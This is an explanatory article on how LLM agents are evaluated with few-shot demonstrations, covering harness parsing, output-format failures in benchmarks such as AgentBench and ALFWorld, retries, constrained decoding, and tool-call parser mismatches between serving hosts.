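# Few-shot prompting in agent evaluation, and how output-format requirements affect the results

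## How a language model is tested as an agent

Few-shot prompting in agent evaluation means showing a language model one or more worked examples before testing it on a task that takes several steps, such as repairing a program or doing chores in a simulated house. An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The model outputs only text, so its actions affect the environment only if another program can read them. Evaluators therefore prescribe a format for actions and often include an example run in the prompt to show it. A model that chooses the right action but writes it in the wrong format can still fail the task, so the score partly measures how well the model follows the format.

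### One turn of the loop

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model. It builds the prompt, reads the model's output, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model can request a tool call, but only the harness can execute it.

In the text game ALFWorld, for example, the agent moves through a simulated home by typing short commands. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the game with a chore in which the agent must examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The harness first sends the model the instructions, the task and an observation that describes the room. If all goes well, the model writes a remark about where paper usually lies and then, on a line that begins with the word "Action", the command "go to coffeetable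 1". The parser, the part of the harness that turns the model's text into an executable action, extracts the command. The environment executes it and returns a new observation, perhaps a list of what is on the table. The harness adds the action and the observation to the prompt and calls the model again.

Suppose the model writes that it would walk over to the coffee table and have a look. A person would understand this, but the parser finds no line beginning with "Action" and has nothing to pass on. Evaluators call this an invalid format. An invalid action is a proper action line with a command that the game does not have, such as flying to the table. The parser can read it, but the environment will not allow it.

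The loop repeats until the task is done, the model signals that it has finished, or the run reaches a limit on turns. The full record of the run, with every observation, thought and action in order, is called its trajectory. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which robots run on the same loop. The model issues one command per turn, and a reply that contains no command ends the task. If a formatting error kept the harness from recognizing a command, the task would therefore end as if the model had decided to stop.

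### Why an exam question is more forgiving

Most older tests of language models resemble exams, with one prompt, one response and one grade. Answer format causes problems there too, but they can usually be fixed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice exam, first gave credit only for a letter inside a specified answer tag. It then added a series of fallbacks based on how models responded: a letter with other words inside the tag, a bare letter, a letter followed by punctuation and text, and finally a phrase such as "answer is B". Under this lenient scoring, a response gets zero only if it fits none of the patterns or names the wrong letter.

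The choice of scoring script can change a model's score substantially. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that the small model Phi-3.5-mini scores 37% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, when the script accepts only answers in the exact template, and 75% when the script extracts answers more flexibly.

Lenient scoring scripts also cause errors. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a model with a modified version of it, also on GSM8K, using a strict and a lenient script. The strict script could not use 271 of the original model's 1,319 answers, about a fifth, because the expected marker was missing or was followed by something other than a plain number. The lenient script takes the last number in the response, so when the modified model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, as it often did, the script recorded 95. The modification raised the score by 5.3 points under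 the strict script but lowered it by 5.5 under the lenient one. *vSkipper* therefore applies the strict script wherever it can read the answer and the lenient one elsewhere.

All these repairs depend on an exam answer being complete before anyone grades it. If the evaluators kept the outputs, they can write a better script and score everything again. An agent's harness, however, has to read each action before it can return the next observation. If it cannot read the third action of a run, the model never receives the observation that should have followed, and nobody knows what it would have done next. Evaluators therefore need to have a lenient parser in place before the run starts. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one between a fixed mapping from input to output and a closed loop, in which each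 action changes what the model sees next.

### Demonstrations and training

A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is the source of these now-usual terms. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into its limit of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

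Few-shot examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so their effect disappears when they are removed from the prompt. Fine-tuning does change the weights, typically using thousands of examples, and its effect lasts. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, a few examples were not enough to teach two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model to combine reasoning and action, but fine-tuning was. With a few trajectories of reasoning and action in the prompt, the models answered questions worse than with any of the three simpler prompting methods tested. After fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories of the same kind, combining reasoning and action became the best of the four methods.

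Brown and colleagues saw that demonstrations convey format as well as content. They called zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what is wanted. Someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for example, has to guess which columns to include. The same problem arises in LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A model given only the passage cannot know that the answer must be exactly one word, and may continue the sentence in some other sensible way. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to reveal the pattern. The zero-shot prompt also had a different layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of examples.

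For an agent, one demonstration is usually a whole successful trajectory, which is far longer than a sentence with a blank in it. Yao and colleagues used one to six demonstrations and noted that complex tasks may need more than a prompt can hold.

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it had been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. That later stage is called post-training, and it now often includes practice at using tools. Most harnesses are designed for models that have been post-trained. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that a base model in an ordinary harness often produces malformed or unstable trajectories, because it hasn't been trained on the chat layout and tool formats that the harness uses.

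"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no demonstrations. A model tested this way may still have seen many examples of the required output format during post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on about 430,000 trajectories from several harnesses, covering software engineering, terminal use, search and other work.

### Where the examples may come from

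Benchmark builders commonly divide their tasks into a training split, a development split for trying out settings, and a test split that produces the reported score. Demonstrations should come from the training split, because a demonstration from the test split would reveal the solution to a scored task. An agent's trajectory can also reveal details of the environment, such as which cupboard in a simulated kitchen holds the pan.

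Brown and colleagues drew their examples at random from each task's training set. Where they could, they used the development set to choose how many examples to include before running the test. Some datasets had no training set, and for one of these, the Winograd collection of ambiguous pronouns, they had to take the examples from the same set they scored. They also tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's pretraining text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

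Agent benchmarks also separate training tasks from test tasks. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues took their demonstrations from the training set and tested on 134 unseen games. A coding task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), in which one agent must train another, provides 655 tasks for training, 73 that the agent may use only to check its progress, and 100 hidden tasks from a different benchmark. Separate splits stop the model from copying an answer, but a demonstration can still closely resemble the test task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld largely to such resemblance.

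### ReAct and AgentBench

Many agent prompts still follow the layout that ReAct supplied, with a thought, then an action, then the resulting observation. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) of the observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action *a*ₜ from the set *A* of actions that the environment allows. ReAct enlarged this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An item from *L*, called a thought, does not change the environment or produce an observation, but it stays in the context and can guide later steps.

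To teach the model the layout, the researchers wrote trajectories by hand and put them in the prompt. In ALFWorld, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best prompt that included thoughts, and in 45% with the best prompt that used the same trajectories without thoughts. The choice of demonstrations mattered almost as much. The researchers had three annotated trajectories for each type of chore and made six prompts from them by varying which two appeared and in what order. Across these six prompts, success with thoughts ranged from 48% to 71%.

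Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built *AgentBench*, which they describe as the first systematic benchmark for language models acting as agents. They tested 27 models in eight environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Typical turns | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions and carries out operations in a Linux terminal | 8 | 144 |
| Database | Works on real databases with SQL queries | 5 | 300 |
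| Knowledge graph | Answers questions by querying a huge store of linked facts | 15 | 150 |
| Digital card game | Commands a team of fish in a turn-based battle | 30 | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a hidden story through yes-or-no questions | 25 | 50 |
| House-holding | Does chores in ALFWorld | 35 | 50 |
| Web shopping | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | 5 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Clicks, selects and types on web pages | 10 | 177 |

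The 1,091 test tasks stayed private, and a development split of 269 tasks was public with its answers. The harness alternated between a user role, which supplied instructions and observations, and an agent role, which responded. Liu and colleagues adapted ReAct's layout so that the thought and the action came in a single turn, and they usually included a simple demonstration. When the history grew past about 3,500 tokens, the harness dropped the oldest turns after the opening instruction and inserted a notice giving the number of messages removed. For models that could only continue a text, it labelled each message with its speaker. Liu and colleagues rescaled the scores in each environment so that the average across models was 1, then averaged over the eight environments, to keep the easier ones from dominating the overall score.

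GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.01. Commercial models averaged 2.15 and open ones 0.51. Liu and colleagues name poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following as the main obstacles to using language-model agents in practice. In the database environment, more than half of all runs ended because of an invalid format, so at least some of the low scores there reflect answers the harness could not read.

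Agent tests in 2026 are much longer than earlier ones. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, for example, allows up to 200 or 250 turns for a single software repair. Built-in tool calling has also become common. The model's interface passes the harness a named function with its arguments, so the harness no longer has to search free text for a command. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses tool calling without demonstrations by default.

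### What a low score leaves open

An agent may score low because the model did not know what to do, because it knew but wrote the action in a form the parser could not read, or because the demonstration misled it. Faulty grading can also lower the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the task descriptions and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

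*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran AgentBench's database environment with the same tools and scoring rule, but in a new harness with structured tool calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and that of Llama-2-70B, an open model, rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, narrowing the gap between them from almost 24 points to about 8. The run records suggest that most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain came from fewer parsing failures. However, the new harness also differed from the old one in other ways, and Llama-2-70B's score in the knowledge graph environment fell from 8% to 2%.

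## How the harness reads an action, and what it does when it cannot

Neither the parser nor the environment can check whether the model meant to take an extracted action. Suppose an agent in a Linux terminal writes that `rm -r logs` would free space, but that it will first check whether any program still uses the logs. If the parser accepts anything resembling a command, the harness will run this one and delete the directory. Evaluators guard against this by requiring actions to have a label or a fixed layout. They decide how strict the rules are and what happens to a reply that breaks them, and both decisions affect the score.

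### The interfaces of AgentBench

Liu and colleagues wrote different rules for each environment in AgentBench. In the terminal, the model had to write a thought and then exactly one of three actions. "Act: bash" introduces a block of commands to run, "Act: answer" submits an answer in parentheses, and "Act: finish" ends a task that needs no answer. The prompt included a short example run in which an agent lists the files in a directory, gets truncated output, then has the system count them and submits 220. If the harness finds none of the three actions in a reply, it ends the run.

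In the database environment, the model can write "Action: Operation" followed by one line of SQL, which must be in a Markdown code block fenced by three backticks. To answer, it writes "Action: Answer" and then a line that begins with "Final Answer". According to the instructions, a reply that fits neither pattern will be "judged as FAIL immediately", and the model cannot try again.

In the card game, the model writes each move in JSON, a notation for data with named fields. It names the fish that will act, chooses between a normal attack and a special ability, and gives the position of the target. If it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts, the harness declares it defeated. The template in the prompt puts the field names in single quotation marks, which standard JSON does not permit, so if a model copied the template exactly, the harness would need a parser that accepts them.

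The household game gives the model a list of available actions at every turn. The model must copy one of them after the label "ACTION", and may write a thought first. Web shopping allows only two kinds of action, searching for keywords and clicking a listed button. An invalid action in web shopping does nothing.

Even GPT-4, the best model in the study, sometimes failed to follow the database format. In one task it had to change the capacity of the Princeton Tigers to 45,000 in a table of teams. GPT-4 explained that this required an UPDATE statement and gave a general template in an SQL block, with placeholders such as "table_name" and "column1". It then described in prose which table, column, value and condition to fill in, and proposed executing the operation. The reply contained no action label and no SQL that would run.

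If the parser had ignored the missing label, it would have sent the placeholders to the database and received an error. Anyone who knows SQL could write the right statement from GPT-4's explanation, but GPT-4 did not write it, so the failure was not purely one of format. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned certain output patterns in training and that these overrode the instructions.

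*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. It tests whether agents improve over a long series of related tasks, and its database format closely resembles AgentBench's. One agent had to record a payment of 75 by member 102. It wrote "Action: Operation" and then a correct INSERT statement, but did not put the statement in a code block, so the run failed. The benchmark counts such runs as format violations, separately from wrong answers, runs in which the agent never submits an answer, and runs that exceed the model's context limit.

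Even with the full transcript, it can be hard to tell which error caused a format failure. In another run, an agent that had to delete some packages from a table sent two SQL statements in one turn, although the rules allowed one. Zheng and colleagues blame this for the failure. But the environment responded with an empty list, as it usually does after a success, and the run ended only after the agent's next reply. That reply was labeled "Action: Answer" but lacked the required "Final Answer" line, which seems at least as likely a cause.

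### How often each failure occurred

Liu and colleagues sorted all runs by how they ended. A "completed" run ended normally, whether or not its result was right. The table leaves out runs that exceeded the model's context limit, which made up at most 3.5% of runs in any environment.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
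| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Digital card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| House-holding | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

Invalid formats occurred in only three environments. For the database, Liu and colleagues point to the strict check and the lack of retries. They add that the required output may have resembled, but not matched, what some models had seen in training. For the card game, they suggest that the long rules confused some models.

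The prompts are another possible explanation. The printed prompts for the database and the card game contain templates but no example run, while those for the terminal, the knowledge graph, the household game and both web environments contain at least one example. The lateral thinking puzzles had no example either, but there the model only had to ask a question. Web shopping had an example and still lost 17.2% of its runs to invalid formats. The environments also differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much an example helped.

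Invalid formats ended 10.4% of the open models' runs and 6.0% of the commercial models' runs, while invalid actions ended 13.6% and 4.6%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the table above, where invalid formats average 13.6% across the eight environments, more than either group's figure. Liu and colleagues may have weighted the runs differently, so the comparison between open and commercial models is safer to use than the exact percentages.

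A format requirement can also come from the agent system, even if the task has none. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents work on a problem together. One of these, AgentVerse, first asks a model to recruit a team, and the model must list a set number of agents in a particular layout. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, AgentVerse did unusually badly on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions from many subjects. Huang and colleagues found that format errors accounted for 52.9% of the failures on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% of those on MATH, a set of competition problems. The remaining failures were wrong answers. These percentages are shares of failures, not of all questions, so they are not comparable with AgentBench's.

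In very small models, format errors can hide almost all other errors. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested tool calling in models with fewer than two billion parameters. Of 658 failures, 588 occurred because the program could not recover any JSON from the reply. Some models had written Python examples or stopped before completing the call. The program recorded only 27 failures as a wrong tool and three as wrong values. But it recorded only the first error it found in each reply, so an unreadable call may also have named the wrong tool.

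Small models do not always fail in this way. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B produced parseable calls in 98% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the prompt source. Many of these calls were still invalid, with the share ranging from 10% to 50% among those kept for analysis. The researchers had filtered the calls first, so these are not the model's ordinary error rates.

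### Asking again

The simplest remedy for an unreadable reply is to let the model try again, which can make a large difference in long runs. If the parser can read each reply with probability *p*, and a single unreadable reply ends the run, the chance of getting through *n* turns is *p*ⁿ, assuming the turns are independent. A household game in AgentBench typically lasts 35 turns, so at a parse rate of 98% the chance of getting through it is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. If the model gets one more attempt at each turn, at the same parse rate, that chance rises to (1 − 0.02²)³⁵, or about 99%.

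In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model that has misunderstood the format will probably make the same mistake again. In the card game, 38.5% of runs ended with an invalid format despite the five attempts. Liu and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so an identical prompt should produce an identical reply. A retry is then useful only if the harness changes the prompt, usually by adding the failed reply and an error message.

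The harness can write a helpful message only if it can detect what was wrong. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes rules that could identify errors in tool calls. The function name must be on the list of tools, all required arguments must be present, every argument must have the right name, and each value must have the right type, such as text or a whole number. A call that books a flight for the wrong day would still pass these checks.

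Some environments give such feedback as part of the task. In one household game, GPT-4 had to find a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the countertop. After searching the cabinets, the sinks and the toilet, it wrote that the task had failed, which was not on the list of actions. The game returned "Nothing happens." GPT-4 then concluded that it had missed something, found the soap on the countertop and went on with the task. If the harness had ended the run at the first invalid action, GPT-4 would not have found the soap.

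With retries, a score measures whether the model can act correctly when it is told about its format errors. That is reasonable if the finished product will also tell the model about them. But a model that needs four attempts for every action can get the same score as one that needs a single attempt, and readers can't see the difference unless the evaluator also reports the retries. If retries count towards the turn limit, some format failures will be recorded as runs that ran out of turns.

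### Choosing the nearest valid action

If the environment has a list of valid actions, the harness can pick the one that most resembles the model's reply. When a reply in the household game had an invalid format, Liu and colleagues' harness compared it with every available action using BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and executed the action with the highest score.

BLEU compares a candidate text with a reference text. For each length *n* from 1 to *N*, it calculates *p*ₙ, the share of the candidate's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with each occurrence in the reference usable only once. The score is

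BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

*N* is usually 4. *BP* penalizes candidates that are too short. It equals 1 if the candidate has at least as many words as the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

Suppose the agent is holding a dirty bar of soap and replies "rinse soapbar 1 in sinkbasin 1" without the required label. In a slightly simplified version of the game, two of the available actions are to clean the soap and to put it in the sink. With *N* = 2, the scores are as follows.

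| Available action | Words shared | Word pairs shared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean soapbar 1 with sinkbasin 1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |
| put soapbar 1 in sinkbasin 1 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.82 |

The harness would put the soap in the sink without cleaning it. "Rinse" and "clean" mean nearly the same here, but BLEU treats them as unrelated and gives credit for the shared word "in". The gap is even wider with the usual *N* = 4, where putting the soap down scores 0.76 and cleaning it scores 0 because the two texts share no three-word sequence.

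The model could recover from this mistake, since the next observation would show that the soap is now in the sink. Picking it up again would take a few turns. The repair can also give a model undeserved credit. A rambling reply that settles on no action still becomes a valid one. In a small room that action may happen to be useful, and the score then reflects the matching rule as well as the model.

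This repair, which turns unreadable replies into valid actions, may partly explain why the household game shows 0% invalid formats. The models may have given many unreadable replies without any run ending because of them, so the 0% does not show that they followed the format.

*LLM Agents*, a documentation page from ARC Prize, describes a strict harness and suggests similar ways to loosen it. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games in which the model must reply with exactly one action name ("RESET" or "ACTION1" to "ACTION6"). The reference harness removes any spaces around the reply and passes it on. If the model adds a comment or returns nothing, the program raises an error and the game ends.

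ARC Prize suggests searching the model's reply for the first valid action name and, if there is none, choosing a random action or repeating the previous one. The sample code would read "ACTION3 would hit the wall, so ACTION5" as ACTION3. It would also restart the game if the model wrote that it was too early to RESET. Choosing a random action keeps the game going, but the final score then depends partly on moves the model didn't choose.

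Neither method would work in AgentBench's terminal, because it allows any valid command and so there is no list to match against. A wrong guess there could also do more damage than misplacing an object.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Retries and matching deal with a bad reply after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing one. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software that runs the model keeps track of which tokens could come next under a grammar, a set of rules that defines all permitted outputs, and excludes the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

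*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ_{*u* ∈ *A*} *p*(*u*) if *t* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

A very small grammar for the household game could look like this:

```
action → verb object
verb   → "open" | "examine"
object → "cabinet" | "fridge"
```

It permits four outputs. Suppose that each word is one token and that the software always picks the most probable allowed token.

1. At the start, the grammar allows only "open" and "examine". The model gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "open" 0.24 and "examine" 0.06. The software excludes "I" and rescales the other two to 0.80 and 0.20, so the first word is "open".
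2. The grammar now allows only "cabinet" and "fridge". The model gives "the" 0.50, "fridge" 0.30 and "cabinet" 0.10. After rescaling, "fridge" has 0.75 and "cabinet" 0.25, so the second word is "fridge".
3. The action is complete, and the only token allowed is the one that ends the reply.

The parser can read "open fridge", but the model's most likely first word was "I", which might have begun "I have already looked in the fridge". The grammar did not allow that sentence, a thought, or a refusal to act. Evaluators can add these options to the grammar, although a required format may still make the model's reasoning less accurate.

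Constrained decoding makes nearly every reply readable, except those that reach the length limit before they are complete. The parse rate is then almost useless as a measure of the model, and correctness has to be measured separately. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. This would be consistent with about a third of the repaired calls having been wrong only in format. Accuracy did not change for a Llama and a Mistral model whose calls were already valid.

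Sometimes the constraint changes which action the model takes. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and one tool, which ran tests on its code. On 22 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write as if it were a tool. A strict setting that ruled out undeclared tools eliminated all 22 wrong calls, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61.

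Wang and Sang distinguish this from recovering a correct call that the parser had missed. Here the model had chosen the wrong action, and the constraint made it write a different one. The 61 is a fair result for the model with the strict setting, but it does not show that the model understood its tools.

### When the format is built in

AgentBench's models had to follow formats that the evaluators devised for the benchmark. With built-in tool calling, a model uses a format it learned in post-training, so the evaluator doesn't have to teach it. But different model families use different notations for tool calls, so the chat template and the parser must both suit the model. The chat template turns the messages and tool descriptions into a single text with the markers used in the model's training. The parser is part of the serving software, which runs the model and handles requests. It looks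 for tool calls in the model's notation and passes each one to the harness.

A mismatch is easy to overlook because the server may return an empty list of tool calls instead of an error. It also returns an empty list when the model's output contains no tool call.

Wang and Sang served Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, with the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, and it scored 0.00 on a set of simple function calls from BFCL. With a template and parser made for this model, the same weights scored 0.96. On a harder set with several turns, the same change raised the score from 0.00 to 0.19.

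To find the cause, Wang and Sang tried every combination of the two templates and the two parsers on 200 requests. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls. With both replaced, the server recognized a call in 196 cases. The model had been writing calls under the old settings too. Wang and Sang searched 100 of the original replies for JSON and found 97 well-formed calls, of which 92 were correct.

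The same mismatch can also hide differences between models. Wang and Sang gave 100 programming problems to five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the unsuitable settings. The server reported no tool calls from any of them. In the raw text, a simple classifier found 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 replies that appeared to contain a call, from the smallest model to the largest. The classifier made some mistakes, but the number of apparent calls clearly rose with model size. Someone who relied on the server's report would have concluded that none of the models used the tool, and the error would have been greatest for the largest one.

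Restoring the calls did not always lead to more solved tasks. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, the better settings raised executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and Sang also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each of two parsers. The working parser raised the number of tool calls executed in training from 10 to 16,844, but the model did no better on new problems.

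Some newer harnesses let the model write a Python program that calls the tools, which creates other format problems. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the two characters `\n`, a code for a line break, where the program needed a real line break. Every script of more than one line written this way failed with a syntax error. GPT-5-nano, an earlier and smaller model, wrote correct scripts with the same instructions, so the prompt alone did not cause the errors. A harness could replace every `\n` with a line break, but that would damage programs that correctly use `\n` inside quoted text.

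### The same weights on different hosts

The same open-weight model is often available from many companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that these companies differ in the variants, context windows and protocols they support. These differences can change how well a model appears to use tools.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a striking case. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and the test concerned Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. A first attempt with the same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

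The investigation found three faults:

- vLLM did not pass on a setting that the chat template needed. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often continued with plain text.
- If an earlier message had no text, vLLM represented the empty text as a list. The template then printed the programming notation for that list into the prompt.
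- The parser expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser raised an error and discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

The first two faults changed the input to the model, and the third was in how the software parsed the model's reply. A badly formed history also made the model more likely to write identifiers in the wrong form, so a better parser alone would have recovered only some of the missing calls.

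After repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the results table gives 1,007 and the text 971). More than 300 calls were still invalid. Some of these used tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet offer for this purpose. Part of the remaining gap therefore came from Moonshot's service rather than the model's weights.

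Moonshot AI found similar problems elsewhere. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test with results from November 2025, reports significant differences in tool calling between hosts, which it compares on how consistently the model decides to call a tool and how many of the calls match the schema. Moonshot later released a broader set of tests with its Kimi K2.6 model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company calls the differences between hosts widespread and warns that users cannot easily distinguish defects in a model from faults in its deployment. Moonshot has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to its own models, but the vLLM investigation supports it with specific faults that others can check.

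Scores on ordinary benchmarks can vary for similar reasons. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discussed an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters whose scores differed between hosts. Microsoft, one of the hosts, traced its low score to an old version of vLLM that always used medium reasoning effort, whatever level was requested.

OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many hosts, has been checking tool calls since August 2025. It tests whether each call's JSON is valid, whether the named tool was offered, and whether the arguments fit the tool's schema. It uses the results to compare hosts. But these checks apply only to calls that the host's parser has recognized. In the mismatch that Wang and Sang studied, the server returned no calls, so there would have been nothing to check. Moonshot's test is better suited to such cases because it also measures how often a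 host returns a call when one is expected.

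## How a demonstration is taken from the training set and what it conveys

When a benchmark has its own action format, evaluators have to explain that format in the prompt. They can describe it in the instructions and show it in use with a demonstration. A demonstration taken from a successful run also shows which actions worked, and in what order, in a setting much like the test. How much it helps with the task itself depends largely on how the evaluators chose it.

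### One run for each kind of chore

ALFWorld's household chores fall into six categories: putting an object somewhere; doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it (three categories); putting two objects somewhere; and examining an object. For each category, Liu and colleagues took one complete and fairly simple successful run from the training set. The harness sends the model the instructions, then the run for the same category as the new chore, and then the description of the new room and chore.

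The runs come from the code published with ReAct. Yao and colleagues had put two in each prompt, and AgentBench uses one.

Liu and colleagues say they include an example because the chores are complex and because of the "high standards required for the output format". They also write that they selected the examples to "better guide the model in accomplishing the objectives", so the examples were meant to help with the chore as well as the format. Matching the example to the category mainly helps with the chore, since a run from any category would show the labels.

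The two aims overlap, though. A cleaning run shows a command such as "clean soapbar 1 with sinkbasin 1". A model that did not know this wording could understand the chore and still write a command the game rejects.

### The spray-bottle run

The paper prints the example for the simple object-placement category. The agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet in a room that includes four cabinets, a countertop and two sinks. In its first turn, it writes a thought that plans to search the room, starting with the cabinets, and then take the bottle to the toilet. The run takes six actions.

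| Action | Result | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| go to cabinet 1 | The agent sees a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle | A labeled thought comes before a labeled action, and every object has a number |
| go to cabinet 2 | The cabinet is closed | A turn can consist of an action alone, and the search continues with the next cabinet |
| open cabinet 2 | The agent sees a candle and spray bottle 2 | Opening a cabinet is a separate action, which comes after walking to it |
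| take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2 | The agent picks up the bottle | The command names the object and the place, with the numbers that the game has just given |
| go to toilet 1 | The agent sees a soap bottle | The agent has to carry the object to its destination before putting it down |
| put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1 | The game confirms the action | The fixed wording is "in/on", and the run ends without a command to finish |

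The instructions already give the two labels and require the model to choose from a list of available actions. They do not mention that the agent must walk to a cabinet before opening it, or that the game ends automatically when the chore is done. The printed example omits the lists of available actions, so a reader sees commands only where the agent uses them.

The search strategy is independent of the output format. Checking the cabinets first, in numerical order, is sensible in this room, but the parser would accept any order. The example also contains no mistakes, so it does not show what to do if the game rejects a command. It does not show what to do if every cabinet is empty either, because the bottle is in the second one.

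GPT-4 had to find and clean a bar of soap in a room with the same furniture as in the spray-bottle run, but with different things in the cabinets. Because this was a cleaning task, GPT-4 would have seen a different example. It also searched the cabinets first, in numerical order, but it may not have needed an example for this, since it remarked that cabinets were likely places to find soap.

GPT-3.5-Turbo attempted the same chore and wrote a correctly labeled thought and action in every turn. It opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2 without going there. The game returned the message that cabinet 1 was closed. The model wrote an apology, opened cabinet 1 again and repeated the cycle several times. It then gave the same reply three times in a row, which the harness counts as a failure. A clearer explanation of the labels would not have helped,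 because the model was already using them correctly.

An example did not guarantee valid commands either. Most household runs ended with an invalid action, even though every prompt contained a successful run.

### A template for shopping

In web shopping, the example comes closer to a general solution. A customer wants a long-lasting perfume in a 6.76-ounce bottle for less than $100. The agent searches for the name, size and price, clicks the first result, selects the 6.76-ounce size and clicks "Buy Now". It does not compare products or open the description to check whether the perfume is long-lasting. The printed instructions never mention the "Buy Now" button, so only the example shows how to complete a purchase.

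Liu and colleagues call this a template that, "when followed simplistically, leads to satisfactory scores". The scoring rule helps to explain why:

reward = *r* × (*a* + *o* + *p*) / (*A* + *O* + 1)

*A* and *O* are the numbers of attributes and options the customer asked for, and *a* and *o* are how many of these the purchased product has. The value of *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor *r* ranges from 0 for the wrong type of product to 1 for the right type.

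Suppose the customer specified one attribute (long-lasting) and one option (the size). An agent buys the right type of product in the right size and within the price limit, but never checks the attribute. If the product isn't long-lasting, the agent still earns (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

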